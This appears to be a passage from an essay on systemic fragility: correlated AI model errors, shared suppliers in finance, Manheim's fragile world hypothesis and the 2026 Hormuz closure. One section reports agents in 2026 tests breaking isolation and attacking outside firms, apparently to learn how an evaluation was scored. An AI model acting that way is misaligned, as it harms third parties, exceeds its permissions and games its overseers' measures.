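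The last two rows show a conflict between accuracy and independence. The mixed group provides much more independent information, but the three strong models still voted more accurately on this test. On a second test, of 300 pairs about safety, the mixed group scored 71% and the strong models 68%. Diversity doesn't always require weaker models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

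Even a full table of correlations between pairs of models doesn't show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three tools each fail on half of all days, and any two fail together on a quarter of days. Given those figures, all three might never fail on the same day, or they might do so on a quarter of days. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 developers all failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while estimates based on pairs predicted a little over 2%. However, that 5.2% is only 17 of 330 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would make every model look wrong at once.

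A majority vote among AI models can be wrong far more often than all the models are wrong at once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models' answers to legal questions by majority vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

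These results support the third step of the argument, but they don't explain why the models' errors coincide. One possible cause is an incomplete training objective that developers share. Hossain and colleagues tested a narrow version of this idea by giving three small models the same kind of further training, and the correlation of their errors fell slightly. Another possible cause is shared data. All these measurements also come from tests, where a shared wrong answer harms nobody.

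### Warnings from financial authorities

Many financial firms have similar aims, and they increasingly buy AI from the same suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which the G20 set up to monitor risks that spread across borders, examined how much financial institutions rely on a few critical providers and how easily they could replace those providers. It also lists correlations between markets among the risks from AI. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the Board considers these risks particularly hard to monitor, partly because data are scarce.

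The Board's warnings became more urgent in 2026. Its chair Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to finance ministers in August that the cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once or spreads through technology they share. Research published by the European Central Bank in November found that institutions could face shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*.

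That finding makes most sense for a failure of the supplier. If a bank uses a model to detect fraud and a fund uses the same model to choose shares, an outage stops both. An error in valuing shares would affect the fund but not the bank's fraud checks. A wave of forced sales like that of August 2007 would require many funds to use similar models for similar trades.

None of these warnings documents an actual loss. In a presentation for the Board's secretariat, Oezcan (2025) described the growth of AI in finance as "not yet transformational" and said that existing rules already address many of the weaknesses. But if authorities can't measure how many firms use the same model, the absence of a known crisis is only weak evidence that the risk is small.

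### Unauthorised actions during tests in 2026

Martin reports that Bailey's letter followed security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which advanced models took unauthorised actions against outside systems. In the best-documented case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

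If METR is right, this incident is stronger evidence of an incomplete objective than either of the software outages. The agents pursued a score that evidently gave too little weight to the rights of outsiders. Many agents took part in the same harmful behaviour, which fits the concern about shared components. The isolation also failed, which was a plain error. The incident isn't a case of accidental steering, because even one agent acting alone would have done wrong by attacking an outside company.

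Some incidents may owe more to human mistakes. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. If a single contractor ran tests for several developers, one mistake in its set-up could affect all of them, much as one faulty CrowdStrike update affected many customers. These cases show that delegates can go wrong together in practice and harm third parties, but not that a small shock would make a whole economy collapse.

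### Repairing a shared system once

Defenders of shared systems reply that they are often better built than the many separate systems they replace, and that one repair helps everybody. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, by Hedden and Raghavan, warns against judging shared algorithms by a quick analogy with farming. One important difference is that farmers had to wait until the next season to plant different seed after the corn blight, whereas a software supplier can change every copy within days.

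Both outages partly support this reply. By 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online, and CrowdStrike had added a check that prevents the same mismatch in new versions. AWS switched off the faulty directory program worldwide until the fault could be corrected, although only one region had failed. If a hundred companies had each written their own program, some would probably have had similar faults, and each of those companies would have had to find and fix its own.

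Suppose a hundred firms can either share a system that is down for 10 hours a year or run separate systems that are each down for 40 hours, independently of one another. Together, the firms lose 1,000 firm-hours a year with the shared system and 4,000 with separate ones. If harm is proportional to the firm-hours lost, sharing does a quarter as much harm. But if harm grows with the square of the number of firms down at once, sharing does about seventeen times as much. The shared system is probably the better choice for a hundred photo-sharing apps, but it might not be for a hundred hospitals in one country.

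A quick repair also improves resilience more than robustness, because it comes only after the damage. The connection that delivers a repair to every machine at once can deliver an error just as fast, as it did in July 2024. Staged updates reduce this danger while keeping the shared system, because some machines run the old version for a few hours or days while others run the new one. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged updates and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

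Errors that AI models share are harder to repair this way. CrowdStrike could find the missing field because its customers' computers crashed. When several models give the same wrong answer, no crash reveals the error, and the matching answers make people less likely to check.

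## The extrapolation to civilisational collapse

People recovered from every failure described so far, within a day after the Iberian blackout and by the next harvest after the corn blight. Manheim doubts that people will always recover. His *fragile world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is nearly certain. In an earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), he wrote that ever-smaller shocks would become likely to cause complete collapse, a claim closer to the strict sense of fragility.

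Much depends on the word "indefinitely". If the chance of collapse stayed at 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance would pass 99% after about 4,600 years, even though fragility never rose. If the risk were 10% in the first century and halved in each later one, the chance that collapse ever happened would be only about 19%. The hypothesis therefore adds something only if fragility keeps rising, and Manheim spends most of the paper arguing that it could.

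### Ordinary inventions that add up

Manheim is extending an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs might have been one if anyone could have made them from glass, metal and a battery.

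Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every small group from doing something terrible, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

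Manheim argues that a civilisation could collapse without drawing a black ball. White and grey balls build on one another, and enough of them may make a civilisation depend on so many working parts that it collapses by default. He presents this as a fifth kind of vulnerability, beyond Bostrom's four.

One of those four, which Bostrom calls a Type-2b vulnerability, is already close to it. A great many people each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the acts together devastate civilisation. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person a fraction of their yearly income but is disastrous if half the world does it, and he guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many people. A buyer who could save 1% by dropping a back-up supplier faces a similar temptation. Bostrom's example is a much worse version of global warming. People may not notice missing buffers until a shock arrives,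 whereas scientists can measure greenhouse gases as they build up.

### Twenty parts that must all work

Manheim's basic model is a system that needs every one of its *N* parts. If part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*_N).

If a system fails whenever any of its twenty parts fails, and each part fails independently in 1% of years, the system fails in 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of years. This is far more often than any single part fails, but slightly less than the 20% found by adding the parts' failure rates.

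The obvious remedy is to install two of everything. A pair fails only if both copies do, which happens in 0.01% of years if they fail independently, and the whole system then fails in only 0.2%. But some causes stop both copies at once:

| Arrangement | Years in which the system fails |
|---|---|
| Twenty single parts | 18% |
| Twenty pairs, all failures independent | 0.2% |
| Twenty pairs, 10% of each part's failures also stop its copy | 2.1% |
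| Twenty pairs, 50% of failures also stop the copy | 9.6% |
| Twenty pairs, 80% of failures also stop the copy | 15% |

If common causes account for even 10% of failures, the duplicated system fails about eleven times as often as it would with independent copies, and an 80% share removes most of the benefit of duplication. Manheim thinks technology is especially prone to common-cause failures. In an ecosystem, several different species can do the same job, but an engineer's back-up is usually almost identical to the original. Programmers also replace duplicated code with a single shared function, which makes errors rarer, but any error that remains affects everything that uses the function.

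The formula doesn't imply that risk rises over time, because better parts can make up for greater complexity. A system with forty parts that each fail in 0.5% of years also fails in about 18% of years. Frequent failure wouldn't fit Manheim's argument, since people who had to repair a system every five or six years would learn a lot about its weaknesses. His fear is much closer to a duplicated system that usually works and then loses both copies at once.

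### Whether fragility keeps rising

Manheim makes three assumptions about how fragility develops, and says the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport, new technology keeps favouring efficiency over resilience. (He uses "resilience" for robustness as well as for recovery.)
2. Economic growth doesn't make resources so plentiful that robustness becomes easy to afford.
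3. Fragility is hard enough to see that some failures come as a surprise.

For the first, Manheim compares a traditional family farm with a modern one. The traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. It could fail, but its few inputs had substitutes, and a farmer in trouble could often borrow from neighbours who were doing better. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers that control irrigation or track feed. If the servers stop, thousands of farms may stop at once. He thinks this risk is probably not critical yet.

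Computer networks seem to be a counterexample, since they have become more efficient and more robust. Manheim replies that engineers designed them that way, and that fault-tolerant designs tolerate the faults their designers expect. Engineers also optimise the protection, for instance by keeping only as many back-ups as a target level of reliability requires. The AWS outage fits this reply well, because the system's designers hadn't planned for a slow program. But if Manheim is right, networks are vulnerable only to unexpected faults, and his reply doesn't show that such faults are becoming more harmful.

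Energy provides evidence against Manheim's claim that most technologies reduce robustness. Over the past two decades the world has cut the energy it uses per dollar of GDP by 32%, and renewable sources have supplied 60% of the growth in electricity production since 2010, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in Business Today's *IMF flags prolonged economic fallout from Middle East war*. An economy that needs less energy for the same output spends less and suffers less when fuel runs short, so here efficiency and robustness rose together. Manheim's assumption can still hold, since it requires only one critical system to become less robust as it becomes more efficient. But he doesn't count how many technologies increase robustness and how many reduce it, so his claim about most of them rests on examples.

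The second assumption would fail in what the engineer Eric Drexler calls "Paretotopia", where resources grow much faster than demand. It would hold in a future the economist Robin Hanson describes, in which simulated minds compete so hard that they use up any surplus. Between these extremes, wealth helps only if somebody spends it on buffers. In the precipice model of supply networks, firms leave the fragile range once reliability is cheap enough relative to the earnings from production, so abundance could make the networks less fragile without any change in motives, though a richer society could also spend its gains on something else.

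The third assumption has more support. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, in which 12% to 13% of a firm's direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the supply chain. The carmakers that ran short of one pigment in 2011 had tried to reduce their supply risks and still missed such a dependence. In *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems* (2020), the physicist Crutchfield suspects that the process that creates fragility also hides it. He is hopeful that researchers can develop tools to find it, but doubts that public debate is sophisticated enough for people to act on the findings.

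Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is more optimistic about seeing danger in advance. A good mechanic can find a fault in a car without knowing all of its tens of thousands of parts, because a rough map of how they fit together is enough. He proposes a similar map of possible technologies that would show where the dangerous ones are. He is responding to Bostrom, though he lists Manheim among those who have discussed Bostrom critically. A map of individual technologies would help less with fragility, which comes from how individually harmless technologies depend on one another. The reconstruction of Hungary's supply network from tax records is a better model for mapping those dependencies, and it suggests that at least part of the problem can be seen.

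Visibility may also matter less than Manheim assumes. He argues that people who can see a weakness can replace expensive general protection with cheaper measures against that particular failure. But they may choose not to take those measures. Traders and governments could see how much oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, and the world still depended on it when war broke out in 2026.

### Losses that stop at bankruptcy

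Manheim blames such neglect on the limit to what a firm can lose. Suppose a power company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would bankrupt it. It gains at most $10 million a year by preventing that failure, so it will reject any safeguard that costs more. Prevention is worth $20 million a year to society if the failure would also cost everyone else $1 billion, and about $1 billion a year if it would cost them $100 billion. In either case, the company will pay no more than $10 million. The gap between the private and social value of prevention therefore widens as the company becomes more important to others.

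Economists have derived in formal models that firms in several kinds of supply network under-invest in safeguards, though some firms overspend to win sales from rivals. Regulators can also require safeguards, and customers can pay for them. Manheim's argument is strongest where nobody has the authority to require safeguards or the incentive to pay for them, as when the victims are spread over many countries.

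He adds that a moderate amount of protection may be worse than it looks. Small failures draw attention to weaknesses and bring in money to fix them. If firms prevent most small failures, engineers keep adding dependencies, and the eventual failure hits a larger, more tightly connected system. He calls this a *complexity overhang* in his draft.

Suppose a system gains one risky dependency a year, and each failure prompts a review that removes them all. Moderate investment then reduces failures from one every five years to one every twenty:

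| How damage grows | Average yearly damage, failure every 5 years | Average yearly damage, failure every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of dependencies | 1 | 1 |
| With the square of the number | 5 | 20 |

In the second row, the investment quadruples average damage. The argument therefore depends on damage growing faster than complexity, and on people learning mainly from failures, though they can also learn from drills, near misses and other people's disasters. But knowing about a weakness isn't always enough to prevent a failure. Red Eléctrica had spotted the gap in its voltage rules before the Iberian blackout.

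### From a failed system to a failed civilisation

A fragile system can fail without bringing down civilisation. Manheim sets three further conditions for collapse. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems. Failures must be rare enough for complexity to build up far beyond what people could maintain or replace. When a failure does happen, it must spread from system to system or hit many of them through a common cause.

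The loss of simpler systems is easy to observe. Firms throw out old equipment, and skills disappear when older workers leave. Even software can be hard to bring back, because an old operating system may need hardware that no factory still makes. In the draft, Manheim imagines two network protocols that each need the other to start. If the network shut down completely, engineers might have to send the older version by post, which would work only if the postal service didn't depend on the network. After the corn blight, by contrast, seed firms could still go back to their older method.

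It is less clear that failures are rare. Large outages and shortages happen often enough to prompt reviews, and CrowdStrike introduced staged updates after one such outage. A complexity overhang develops only if a civilisation misses the warnings, and failures every few years provide them. This could change if the remaining failures become rarer.

Collapse needs a cascade or a common cause because independent failures would almost never coincide. If food, power, water, transport and communication each independently failed in 1% of years, all five would fail in the same year about once in ten billion years. Manheim gives two examples of shared weakness, neither of which came anywhere near a collapse. A fault at Salesforce, whose software many firms use to manage customers, briefly stopped sales work across several industries. The Spectre security flaws affected processors from different designers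 because all of them used the same technique to speed up calculations, so using a competitor's product would have given no protection.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) places these mechanisms in a wider framework that divides the risk of global catastrophe into four parts. It uses the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough threshold for such a catastrophe. A hazard is the initial event, such as a pandemic. Vulnerability is whatever makes the system suffer badly from that event. Amplification is the process by which the damage outgrows the original event, as when a single ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change, and is greatest after a catastrophe, when people may be unable to rebuild what they lost.

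They argue that three trends have increased vulnerability: closer connections between countries, less diversity (in staple crops, for instance) and greater reliance on technology that no individual fully understands. They accept that all three bring benefits. Connections protect against small shocks, because a region with a poor harvest can import food, but they can spread large ones. The paper compares this to tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall, which makes each ladder much less likely to fall but means that if one falls, they all do.

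The world may be getting more robust to small shocks and less robust to large ones at the same time, rather than simply more or less fragile. Manheim argues that moderate investment has the same effect. But Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a way to organise causes and don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. They also cite Manheim on the loss of simpler alternatives, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for that condition.

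### The closure of a strait

The war that began in the Middle East on 28 February 2026 tested how well the world can substitute for something it relies on. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The strait also carried a third of internationally traded urea, a major fertiliser. Natural gas exports fell by 95%, according to an International Trade Centre analysis reported in Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026). The IMF noted in a post, covered by News Ghana's *IMF Flags Historic Oil Shock Threatening Global Growth and Food Security*, that by late March Gulf states had cut oil production by at least 10 million barrels a day and urea cost 50% more than before the war.

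The oil market adjusted in several ways. Gulf producers sent some oil through other ports. According to IMF figures in Business Today, producers elsewhere added 2 million barrels a day, owners of stocks released 4 million, and in the second quarter consumers had to use about 5 million less. Only the 2 million was new supply. The IMF warned in October that the relief from stocks was temporary. Lower demand was partly a loss in itself, since some people and firms went without.

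Fertiliser was harder to replace. Business Today's *Not just oil* describes a study by the Kiel Institute, a German centre for economic research, that traces the effects from gas to fertiliser to food. Fertiliser buyers often have yearly contracts, and a farmer who misses a planting season can't make up for it later. Even so, in the institute's simulations a full closure raises world food prices by just under 3%, not counting the effects of panic buying and speculation.

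The forecast effect on total output was also limited. In April the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 if the conflict was short and by around 2% in a severe case (Asoodani, *Strait of Hormuz closure threatens global economy, IMF warns*, 2026). In June the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, warned that a disruption lasting into 2027 would push some countries into recession (AsiaOne, *Disruption of Mideast energy supplies into next year would slam global economy*, 2026).

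The IMF's severe case would leave world output about 1.3% lower than its earlier forecast. Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation is a loss nearly forty times as large that lasts more than a decade. A very large shock to a known weak point seems to have done serious but limited damage, which counts against the view that the world economy is already close to collapse. But GDP can understate the loss of necessities. Fertiliser is a tiny part of world output, yet most people now depend on industrial farming for their food. The closure also left power grids, banks and communications working, whereas Manheim is concerned with several critical systems failing at once.

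One episode also cannot refute a forecast about the indefinite future. A better test would compare the damage done by shocks of similar size over several decades. If Manheim is right, that damage should increase over time in at least one critical system.

### Collapse and recovery

Historians of collapse usually mean something less final by the word than Manheim does. Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity (Roman 2023, *Theories and Models*). Existential Crunch's *Mapping out collapse research* describes an older theory, in which a society collapses when it no longer has the energy to sustain its complexity. Complexity is a growing burden in that theory, but in Manheim's account its benefits can outweigh its burdens right up until the system fails, so a society would have less reason to cut back in time.

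Arnscheidt and colleagues describe global collapse as a rapid change to a state in which the world can no longer feed and supply most people. They consider it unclear whether humanity could recover. Survivors could take metal from ruined cities instead of mining it, but most of the easily accessible fossil fuels, which may have been essential to the first industrial revolution, would be gone. Small, scattered populations might also be unable to cooperate well enough to survive, even if they were large enough to be genetically viable.

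Manheim concedes in the draft that some self-sufficient group would probably survive even a near-complete collapse of food supplies. But he argues that shortages would develop gradually, giving desperate people time to find such groups and fight them for what they had. This is possible, but it is a separate claim about conflict that the argument about efficiency and complexity doesn't support.

A weaker version of the hypothesis avoids some of these difficulties. EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a 2024 entry on a site for people interested in effective charity, suggests that collapse may not be inevitable but could still matter as much as extinction to those who care most about the far future. Rebuilding would be very hard, and might get harder each time. If civilisation had an 80% chance of recovering from each collapse, it would have about a 51% chance of surviving three.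 Nobody knows the real chance of recovery, and this version of the hypothesis depends on it being low.

### Remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, prevent crimes, and govern globally. He has little hope for general restrictions or for changing motives, and concludes that a general solution would need much stronger policing and global governance. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the footage and audio for signs of an attack.

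Manheim agrees that global governance and restrictions on technology could help, but thinks that changing motives and preventive policing would not. In a fragile world, the danger comes from people doing ordinary jobs well, so there is no attacker to catch. A single worldwide monitoring system could even become a new common point of failure. Arnscheidt and colleagues similarly warn that any system built to govern complexity becomes part of it and may make matters worse.

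Manheim recommends that funders instead invest in technologies that increase robustness, and ask how other technologies might fail and what else would fail with them. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend back-ups for critical infrastructure, a variety of ways to respond to a disruption, and dividing large systems into modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others.

Manheim also recommends low-cost measures wherever people can identify fragility. By his own argument, these could backfire if they only made failures rarer. Dividing systems into modules and keeping simpler alternatives available are safer in this respect because they limit how large a failure can become. For example, a town that can still run its water supply by hand will lose less in an ordinary power cut, so the precaution is useful whether or not civilisation is heading for collapse.
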